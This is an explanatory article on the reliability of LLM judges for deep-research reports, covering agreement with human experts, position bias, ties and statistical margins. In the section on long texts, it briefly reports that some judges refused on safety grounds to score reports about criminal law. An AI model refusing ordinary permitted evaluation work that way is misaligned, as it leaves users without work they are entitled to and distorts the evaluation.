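Reference material helps most when it contains the answer. Criteria help a lot on the DeepResearch Bench reports, but they make the judges worse on the content of surveys and on medical insight. The best of the 32 combinations of judge and setting, Qwen3-Max with reference material, averaged 67%, and only 12 got above 60%. A stronger model wasn't reliably a better judge, since GPT-5.2 did worse than Qwen3-32B with the plain prompt. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered its average from 57.6% to 52.5%.

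The experts who scored the DeepResearch Bench reports (first row) had an agreement rate of 68.44% with one another. The judges' 70.8% with criteria is slightly higher, but the comparison favors them a little because Chen and colleagues compared them with the average of three experts. Averaging cancels out some of each expert's quirks, so a fourth expert measured against that average would probably also do better than 68%. A judge with good criteria still seems to come fairly close to a person on this dataset, unlike a judge with a plain prompt.

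The figures below 50% for RealDeepResearch understate how well the judges agree with people, most likely because of ties. If a judge gives two reports the same score and people prefer one of them, the pair counts as an error. A judge that often repeats scores can therefore fall below 50% even if it tends to score better reports higher. Every judge in every setting had a positive Spearman rank correlation with the annotators on these reports, between 0.18 and 0.38. Chen and colleagues treat 50% as the level of random guessing, which is too strict for a judge that can tie.

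The eight judges don't include any that DeepConsult papers are known to have used (o3-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), so these percentages don't apply directly to published DeepConsult results.

### What goes wrong when the text is long

Chen and colleagues describe how an LLM judge can mistake a comprehensive report for a useful one. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules could face any direction. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the program's syntax, a rival program and other general topics, but spent only a few sentences on the unknown direction, which was the point of the question. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human annotators gave it 5.87.

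In another case, the user wanted to know how to implement Streamable HTTP, a communication method from Anthropic. Most of the 14,000-token report described a different feature, the way Anthropic's standard API streams its replies. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. A short answer about the wrong feature would have had the same fault, but it would have contained far fewer correct, relevant-looking details to distract the judge.

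Length alone doesn't explain the judges' errors. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length for RealDeepResearch, the surveys and the reasoning texts. It peaked in the second-shortest group on DeepResearch Bench, and some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing.

Some judges also relied heavily on the order of the texts. Chen and colleagues had judges compare two texts, then swapped the texts and counted how often a judge picked the same position again, reversing its verdict. A judge choosing at random would do this half the time. On creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B without reasoning to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

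In other cases, the judge gave no verdict. The four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, and with a reference and criteria added, some prompts exceeded the model's context window. Some judges also refused, on safety grounds, to score reports about criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted all of these cases as errors, so they account for part of the measured inaccuracy.

### When either of two judges will do

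LiveResearchBench reported a much larger gain from redesigning the judge's task. A judge asked for a score from 1 to 5 matched people less than half the time, according to the conference slides, or under 60% of the time, according to the paper. Wang and colleagues then split the task into narrower checks, and agreement on these ranged from 82% to 100%.

The definition of agreement changed from one check to the next. The appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues explains what the human experts did for five of the six:

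| Aspect | Reported agreement | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | Chose the judge closest to their own view on 72 checklist items |
| Presentation | 98.3% | Did the same for 300 items |
| Depth of analysis | 92.5% | Did the same for 40 comparisons on which three judges had disagreed |
| Citation association | 85.9% | Confirmed or rejected 128 problems that the judges had flagged |
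| Consistency | 82.0% | Did the same for 128 contradictions |

The slides add a figure of 87.1% for the sixth check, citation accuracy.

For presentation and coverage, the expert first answered each yes-or-no question alone, then read the verdicts and reasons of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet and picked the one or two that fitted best, or none. Wang and colleagues counted a success if the choice included Gemini or GPT-5. This rule is generous because whenever those two judges disagree, one of them must match the expert. Two judges that answered by coin toss would pass 75% of the time.

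Gemini and GPT-5 disagreed on 16.4% of the questions about presentation. Gemini alone matched the expert in 95% of cases and GPT-5 in 85%. The benchmark averages the two judges' marks, so when they differ, the report gets half a point whichever is right. The average of the two match rates, 90%, therefore describes the published scores better than 98.3% does.

The 92.5% for depth has the same problem, and it covers only the difficult comparisons. Wang and colleagues also had an expert decide 40 comparisons on which all three judges agreed, without seeing their verdicts. The expert agreed with the judges in 95% of them. This result is cleaner, but it applies only to comparisons clear enough for all three judges to agree, which were 78.8% of the total.

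The 82.0% and 85.9% measure whether the problems the judges found were real, but not how many they missed. If a report contains ten contradictions and the judge lists only two, its agreement by this measure is 100%, but the report gets a consistency score of 90 instead of 50. A single false alarm often doesn't change the score, so Wang and colleagues expect agreement on the final scores to be even higher, but problems the judge misses can outweigh this effect.

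The redesigned checks are probably a real improvement, since experts could record any disagreement with a judge's yes-or-no answers. But the rise from under 50% to between 82% and 100% doesn't show how large the improvement is, because the kind of agreement measured changed along with the method.

### Asking whether a score looks reasonable

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% agreement for the RACE judge on DeepResearch Bench, where human experts had agreed with one another only 68.44% of the time. To check the judge, five annotators reviewed ten of its evaluations, with 254 criteria in all. Five evaluations were of reports by DualGraph, the research agent the paper presents, and five were of reports by OpenAI's agent. The annotators read the tested report and the reference report without knowing which agent wrote them. For each criterion, they saw the judge's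 scores and reasoning and marked them "reasonable" or "unreasonable". They chose "reasonable" 1,238 times out of 1,270, which gives the 97.5%.

Asking people whether they agree with a judge's score and explanation is a weaker test than having them grade the report independently, because a person who would have given a report 6 out of 10 may well accept an 8 that comes with a plausible explanation. Reading the explanation first also makes people less likely to notice what it leaves out.

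Small differences in the judge's scores that an annotator would accept can decide the ranking. If the judge gives the tested report 7 on every criterion and the reference report 8, the RACE score is 7/15, or 46.7 out of 100. If the scores are reversed, it is 8/15, or 53.3. Many annotators would call both sets of scores reasonable for two good reports, yet the gap between these RACE scores is wider than the gap between OpenAI's agent and DualGraph on the same leaderboard.

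The 32 "unreasonable" marks were spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. If the annotators had objected at random at the same rate, their marks would have fallen on about 30 criteria. So although all five found the judge nearly always acceptable, they hardly agreed on where it had gone wrong.

Shi and colleagues report that the annotators agreed with one another at 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when nearly every answer is the same. Fleiss's kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two people, would be below 0.1 for the same answers, because the annotators shared no objections and kappa treats near-universal approval as something that chance would also produce.

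A high rate of "reasonable" marks rules out a judge that invents faults or gives scores unrelated to the text, but it can't show that people would have ranked the reports in the same order.

### How often experts agree with one another

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in which experts had to choose between two reports. They study a method for generating research ideas. An automated system develops the ideas, tests them in experiments and writes reports, which GPT-5.5 then compares. To check GPT-5.5's judgments, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports using the same criteria as GPT-5.5, and five people saw each of the ten pairs.

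GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts in 68% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 58%. GPT-5.5 also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. This describes their results accurately, but it doesn't mean the judge is more perceptive than the experts. Any judge that usually sides with the majority will agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with each other. For example, when five experts split three to two, two randomly chosen experts agree 40% of the time, while a judge that picks the more popular report agrees with 60% of the experts.

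By the same arithmetic, with five people per pair and 58% agreement between them, a judge that sided with the majority on all ten pairs would agree with between 72% and 78% of individual verdicts. So 68% isn't far below the best possible result. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty is large, and Artiles and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%.

An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often people agree with each other. No judge could have matched individual experts 90% of the time in this study, so a figure that high would have indicated a mistake in the calculation.

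### Accurate verdicts and misleading totals

People agree more easily about narrow questions. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 144 research tasks with 44,102 criteria. A report meets a criterion if it covers a particular connection between two topics, taken from Wikipedia. The paper compares three judges' verdicts with 3,695 human-reviewed labels from 12 reports.

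Their measure is macro-F1. The F1 score for each label combines two shares: how many of the judge's uses of the label were correct, and how many of the true cases the judge found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores across the labels, so a judge can't do well by always giving the most common label. If 70% of the criteria were unmet, a judge that always answered "unmet" would have 70% raw agreement but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

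| Judge | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

The third label is "partially satisfied", which the two-label version counts as unmet. All three judges agreed less with the human reviewers when this label was included, as in the study by Sharma and colleagues. DeepSeek's large drop suggests that it detects roughly the same things in a report as the other two judges but differs from the human reviewers on what separates partial coverage from full coverage, or from none.

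Accurate verdicts on single criteria don't guarantee an accurate overall score. Huang and colleagues also had three experts rate 72 reports, six for each of 12 tasks, from 1 to 10 on breadth, depth and overall quality. When they scored each report by the share of criteria it satisfied, the Spearman correlation with the experts' overall ratings was 0.597. They then kept the verdicts but changed the formula to give each main research direction equal weight and to reward reports that follow a chain of related facts without gaps. The correlation rose to 0.833.

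With the same judge, changing how the program added up its answers raised agreement with the experts from moderate to strong. The final formulas reached a Kendall's tau of 0.70 to 0.75 on the three ratings, which means that, leaving ties aside, they put about 85% to 88% of pairs of reports in the experts' order.

On DeepConsult, too, people might agree with every verdict on the four dimensions and still disagree with the overall win rate.

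### Readers who often see no difference

In *VeriTrace*, four annotators with PhD-level training, none of them an author of the paper, compared the VeriTrace agent's reports with WebWeaver's on 20 DeepResearch Bench queries. They did not know which agent had written which report, and they judged four dimensions separately for each query. Their 320 verdicts were 160 wins for the VeriTrace agent, 134 ties and 26 losses.

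Readers preferred VeriTrace 50% of the time and called a tie 42% of the time. This gives a win rate of 50%, a half-credit win rate of 71% and a non-tie win rate of 86%. All three are correct, but the choice between them matters a great deal because ties were so common. "Readers preferred VeriTrace 86% of the time" would be a misleading summary, because the 86% excludes ties.

The readers also differed in how often they called a tie. The one who recorded 29 wins, 50 ties and 1 loss called a tie in 63% of comparisons, while the other three did so in 35%. That reader's win rate was well below the others' average (36% compared with 55%), but the non-tie win rate was higher (97% compared with 84%). Readers, like LLM judges, apparently vary in how large a difference they need to see before they name a winner.

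All four annotators preferred the VeriTrace agent overall, with win margins of 30 to 56 points, and their preference was strongest on insight. The RACE judge's scores also favour the agent. In *VeriTrace*, its largest lead over WebWeaver is on insight, 56.1 to 51.3, and it trails slightly on comprehensiveness, 51.5 to 51.8. This agreement supports both the ranking of the two agents and the claim that they differ most on insight.

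The paper's comparison doesn't give an agreement rate because it covers overall results, not the verdicts on individual reports. It is also weak evidence about the judge on DeepConsult, where the questions and the opposing reports are different. That judge called only 9.1% of the VeriTrace agent's comparisons ties, but this may be because OpenAI's older reports were easier to tell apart from VeriTrace's than WebWeaver's were.

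### Is human preference the right standard?

All of these tests measure the judge against human verdicts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) question whether the most common kind of verdict, a person's choice between two reports, is a suitable standard. They worry that a single preference can be too simple to capture what an expert expects of a report. To examine this, they validated ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of scientific questions for deep-research systems, against human preferences in the usual way, then looked for weaknesses and confounding factors in that validation.

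Researchers found that preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems. To check an individual metric, such as citation quality, evaluators need experts to assess that aspect explicitly. Even then, subjectivity remained a major difficulty.

A judge can rank agents correctly even if it agrees with people about individual reports little more often than chance. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B on 60% of queries, and the judge does too, but on an unrelated selection of queries. They agree on a given query 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, which is barely better than a coin toss. Yet both rank A above B, and with enough queries they give A the same win rate. This judge can help someone decide which agent to buy, but not which of two reports is better.

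Comparing a judge's choices with people's overall preferences can be misleading when the judge is meant to assess a single metric, such as citation quality. Suppose report A has better citations, report B is easier to read, and a reader prefers B. A judge that looks only at citations is right to pick A, but the comparison counts that choice as wrong. Conversely, if good citations usually come with good writing, a judge that ignores citations and rewards the writing will match people's preferences and appear to be a valid measure of citation quality.

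The need for experts is consistent with the cases from LongJudgeBench. A reader who didn't know what Streamable HTTP was could easily have rated 14,000 tokens on a different subject as highly as Qwen3-Max did. That reader and the judge would have agreed closely even though both were wrong.

A report exists to be useful to its reader, so it is reasonable to measure readers' preferences, even ones that are hard to explain, when the readers asked the question and will act on the answer. Most annotators, however, compare two long reports on a subject someone else chose, and they never find out whether following the advice would have worked.

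The argument implies that DeepConsult's columns need different checks. Asking business readers which of two reports they prefer could test whether the overall win rate ranks the agents sensibly. It couldn't validate the completeness column, since a reader may prefer a less complete report because it is shorter. Validating that column would require people who know the subject well enough to notice what is missing, and who judge completeness separately from other qualities.

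## How many queries and repeated runs does a difference need?

Even with a judge that always agreed with people, an agent's win rate would change if the questions were different or the agent wrote its reports again. *VeriTrace* lists DeepConsult win rates of 81.1% for its own agent and 75.2% for WebWeaver without a margin of error, so readers have to work out whether chance could explain the gap.

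### Three sources of chance

Chance affects a win rate in three ways. You.com picked 102 queries and could have picked others. An agent writes a different report each time it answers the same query. A judge may give a different verdict when it compares the same two reports again.

Suppose an evaluator uses *n* queries, collects *m* reports per query from the agent and runs *k* trials on each report. The variance of the average result is

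σ²(queries)/*n* + σ²(reports)/(*n* × *m*) + σ²(trials)/(*n* × *m* × *k*)

where each σ² measures how much results vary for that reason. This is a simplified version of a formula that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, derive for judges that score texts. The number of trials appears only in the last term, so more trials reduce only the judge's share of the chance error. More reports per query reduce the last two terms, and more queries reduce all three.

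In an invented example, 0-10 scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between queries, 1 point between reports on the same query and 1 point between trials on the same report. The standard error, the square root of the variance above, is the typical size of the chance error in the average:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 102 queries, one report each, one trial | 0.204 |
| 102 queries, one report each, six trials | 0.183 |
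| 102 queries, one report each, unlimited trials | 0.179 |
| 102 queries, three reports each, one trial per report | 0.169 |
| 204 queries, one report each, one trial | 0.144 |

Here three reports with one trial each are worth more than a single report with unlimited trials.

More trials with the same judge also can't remove that judge's consistent biases, which have a separate term in the full formula. Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models that also served as judges. When one judge made all the calls, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of simulated evaluations. Rotating among the five judges, with the same number of calls, reduced this to 20%.

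### How much do repeated runs differ?

*DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on a small open research agent, measures how much each step of a run varies when repeated. Its developers sent 100 search queries to Google twice. The two top-ten lists shared 7.7 results on average when the searches were close together in time, and 6.0 when they were a week apart. The developers then had GPT-4.1 answer the same questions twice using web search. The judged scores differed by 17.1 points on HealthBench, which has medical questions, and by 9.8 on ResearchQA, which has scholarly ones. When GPT-4.1 judged the same answers twice, the average scores changed little, from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA.

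The contrast is smaller than it looks because the 17.1 is presumably the average gap on a single question, while the judging figures are averages over a whole benchmark, where gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Over 900 questions, gaps of that size would usually shift the benchmark average by less than a point.

In the reported results, overall benchmark scores for research reports vary little from run to run. The VeriTrace agent's RACE score had a standard deviation of 0.31 points over three full runs on DeepResearch Bench, and WebWeaver's was 0.34. *MiroEval* (2026) repeats only the judging, three times on 30 research tasks. The overall scores of four agents had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6, and their order never changed. Factual accuracy was less stable: one Google system scored 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7, probably because the checker searches the web again each time. *TaxoBench* (2026),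 which tests how well agents find and organize research papers, reports more variation when agents have to search than when they all get the same input.

Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, though. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 when the whole task was repeated. When only the judging was repeated, they were 0.95 and 0.79. Kimi's scores thus seemed to vary more when less of the process was repeated. The two tests used somewhat different settings, but with only three runs, chance alone could easily produce this result. Assuming normally distributed scores, the VeriTrace agent's standard deviation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 1.9.

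Researchers have repeated coding tests more often. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs for each of twelve setups on the same coding benchmark. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement on that benchmark takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

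### The margin on 102 queries

The VeriTrace agent's average RACE score over three runs is 1.83 points higher than WebWeaver's. That is about seven times the standard error implied by the variation between runs, so the agent would almost certainly score higher again on the same 100 questions. It might not score higher on 100 different questions, and repeating runs on the same ones can't show whether it would.

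*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. Even if each model gives the same answers on every run, a lead of two questions is too small to show that the second model is better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

The usual 95% interval for a win rate *w* on *n* queries is

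*w* ± 1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

An agent that wins 80 of 102 queries has a win rate of 78.4%. The formula gives a margin of 8.0 points, so the interval runs from about 70% to 86%. Cutting the margin to 4 points would take about 400 queries, and cutting it to 2 points about 1,600.

This margin covers all three sources of chance, because each query has its own report and its own verdict, and random variation in both adds to the spread of the results. It doesn't cover errors from a judge that consistently prefers the wrong report. It also assumes the queries are a random sample of the questions that matter to the reader. You.com drew its 102 queries at random from 500 it had generated itself, so the margin applies at best to the kind of questions You.com generated.

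### Four verdicts on the same report

The VeriTrace agent's 81.1% combines 408 verdicts, but the judge reached four of them on each pair of reports. If the agent misunderstood a query or found poor sources, its report could lose on several dimensions at once, and the extra verdicts would partly repeat the first. The larger count therefore doesn't justify halving the margin of error.

If ρ is the average correlation between verdicts on the same query, the 408 verdicts contain about as much information as 408/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones. For a win rate of 78%:

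| Correlation between dimensions | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 408 | 4.0 points |
| 0.3 | 215 | 5.5 points |
| 0.5 | 163 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 102 | 8.0 points |

The VeriTrace agent won 331 verdicts and WebWeaver won 307, a lead of 5.9 percentage points. If we treat all the verdicts as independent, the margin of error is 5.7 points, so the lead is barely statistically significant by the conventional threshold. If the dimensions are as strongly correlated as the published win rates allow, the margin is 8.5 points, and the interval runs from a deficit of 2.6 points to a lead of 14.4. The true margin depends on how correlated the dimensions are, which the paper doesn't report.

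### Comparing two agents on the same queries

The calculation above also doesn't account for the fact that both agents answered the same queries. A query that is hard for both shouldn't count as evidence for either. A paired test uses only the difference between the agents on each query.

The simplest paired test for a plain win rate ignores every query on which both agents beat the reference report or both failed to, then checks whether the remaining queries split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The published totals don't include this split, but they limit what it can be.

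On completeness, the VeriTrace agent won 100 queries and WebWeaver won 87. Depending on how these wins overlap, the queries that only one agent won split between 15 to 2 and 13 to 0 in VeriTrace's favor. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to 2 only about once in 400 attempts, and 13 to 0 is rarer still. Completeness has the widest gap of the four dimensions, and choosing it for that reason makes a chance result up to four times as likely, or about 1 in 100. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for VeriTrace's lead, at least by this judge's standards.

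On instruction following, the VeriTrace agent won 75 queries and WebWeaver won 69. If VeriTrace won every query that WebWeaver won, plus six others, then the queries that only one of them won split 6 to 0. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. But the totals also fit a split of 33 to 27, which could easily happen by chance. Only the results for each query could show which split occurred.

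For the overall win rate, a bootstrap is more practical. A program draws 102 queries at random, with replacement, from the original 102, keeping both agents' verdicts on all four dimensions together for each query. It calculates the difference between the two overall win rates, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Keeping the verdicts together accounts for both the pairing and the correlation between dimensions. The same procedure works for average scores and non-tie win rates.

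The data would fit in a small spreadsheet with a row for each of the 102 queries and a column for each agent's outcome on each dimension, eight columns in all. Eight more could hold the scores. *VeriTrace* already uses paired tests for RACE. One experiment removed most of the agent's ability to reorganize its research plan. On nine queries where the full agent had often used that ability, scores fell by an average of 4.61 points. A Wilcoxon test, which uses the size and direction of each query's change, gave a *p*-value of 0.008, so nine queries can be enough when the change is large and consistent.

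Wang offers a rule of thumb for readers who don't have results for each query. On many benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between two models in a paired comparison is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. If this also holds for judges' verdicts, which nobody should take for granted, we can estimate how many queries a comparison needs. The following figures assume win rates near 78%, one verdict per query and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

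| True difference | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 135 |
| 6 points | about 375 |
| 5 points | about 540 |
| 2 points | about 3,400 |

Expanding DeepConsult to 375 queries would require writing new ones, but agents can answer the existing queries several times. Repeated answers help more in a paired comparison than in scoring a single agent, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between queries. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 with it. Combining pairing with repeated answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

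Developers who compare two versions of an open model can also have both versions use the same random numbers to choose their words, so neither gets luckier draws. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on benchmarks with correct answers, this method gave the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples than independent sampling. In pairwise comparisons, it can change the win rates. For example, two identical copies of a model would normally each win some comparisons by luck, but with shared random numbers they would write the same text and always tie. The method can't control which pages a search engine returns.

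### A perfect score from 22 queries

The non-tie win rate needs a wider margin of error than the plain win rate suggests because it excludes ties. If 30% of 102 queries are ties, only about 71 remain, and the margin of error for a given non-tie win rate grows by about 20%.

The clearest case is in *FS-Researcher*, where the version running on GPT-5 has a non-tie win rate of 1.000 on completeness. The percentages suggest a sample of 29 queries, so this rate probably reflects 22 wins, 7 ties and no losses. These counts are inferred, and they don't fit easily with the paper's statement that all scores are averages over three runs.

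The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for a perfect record, which is absurd after only 22 comparisons. The lower limit of an exact interval is the true win rate at which 22 wins in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. That rate is the 22nd root of 0.025, or about 0.85. The agent could therefore lose one in seven decided comparisons in the long run and still have won all 22 of these.

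The Claude version ran on 20 queries. Its percentages fit 60 verdicts per dimension, which would be three runs per query. It won every verdict on completeness. The lower end of the confidence interval for that win rate is 0.94 if all 60 verdicts are independent, and 0.83 if only the 20 queries are. The right value is probably in between, because repeated runs produce new reports on the same questions.

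On writing quality, the same version's figures match 12 wins, 25 ties and 23 losses, a non-tie win rate of 0.343 against the reference reports. Even if all 35 decided verdicts were independent, the interval would run from about 0.21 to 0.51, which includes an even split of 0.5. The agent's writing may well be worse than that of OpenAI's agent, but this sample is too small to confirm it.

Larger samples can be expensive. On DeepResearch Bench questions, the VeriTrace agent cost $9.31 per query with Claude and $0.63 with the smaller Qwen model. At those prices, three runs on 20 queries would cost about $560 with Claude. Three runs on all 102 DeepConsult queries would cost about $2,850 with Claude and under $200 with Qwen.

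### Correcting the judge with human labels

Adding queries narrows the interval around the judge's win rate, which may differ from the win rate people would give. If the judge favours new agents more than readers do, even a test with 10,000 queries will overestimate how often readers would prefer those agents.

Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a small set of human verdicts. The judge assesses all the comparisons, and people assess a random subset. Counting a win as 1 and anything else as 0, the corrected estimate is

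corrected win rate = judge's win rate on the unlabelled comparisons − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) on the labelled ones

Suppose a benchmark has 500 comparisons, and people label 100 of them. On the other 400, the judge gives the new agent a 78% win rate. On the labelled 100, the judge counts 76 wins and people count 70. The judge's win rate is 6 points too high on the labelled comparisons, so we subtract 6 points from 78% to get a corrected win rate of 72%.

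The variance of this estimate has two parts:

variance of the judge's verdicts/400 + variance of the differences between judge and people/100

If the judge and the human raters disagreed on 10 of the 100 labelled comparisons, 8 in the new agent's favour and 2 against, the 95% margin is 7.3 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give 70% with a margin of 9.0 points, so the judge's extra verdicts reduce the margin by 1.7 points.

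The judge's verdicts don't always help. If the judge and the people had disagreed on 22 comparisons, 16 one way and 6 the other, the margin would be 9.9 points, which is wider than if the judge were ignored. Agreement below 80% is common for research reports, so this is a realistic problem. PPI++, a refined version of the method, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict human verdicts poorly. In this example it would reduce the margin to about 8.3 points.

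In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) test such corrections in simulations and on a real-data example. They also prove that when each verdict is either a win or not, no correction of this kind is more precise in large samples than PPI++ with the best weight.

The correction requires the labelled comparisons to be a random sample of all the comparisons. If people label only the shorter reports, and the judge makes more mistakes on long ones, the correction will be too small. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, although experts often disagree about long reports.

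Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer a different correction. It uses the judge's sensitivity, *s* (how often it recognizes a win that people see), and its specificity, *c* (how often it recognizes a comparison that people don't count as a win):

corrected win rate = (judge's win rate + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

In the first example, the judge recognized 68 of the 70 human wins and 22 of the 30 other cases, which gives a corrected win rate of about 73%. This correction still works if the share of wins differs between the labelled set and the rest, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased then, but Chen and colleagues find that it gives narrower intervals when the labelled sample is random.

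For this reason, an evaluator who calibrates the judge on one agent and then tests another might prefer the method of Lee and colleagues. The method would still give wrong results if the second agent's reports had a feature that misleads the judge, such as prominent citations, because the judge's error rates would change.

Both methods need many human verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculate that a margin of 5 points takes about 200 labelled examples for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that reports a 30% win rate, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. DeepConsult has only 102 queries, so evaluators who can collect 200 human labels for a benchmark of that size could have people compare every pair of reports instead.
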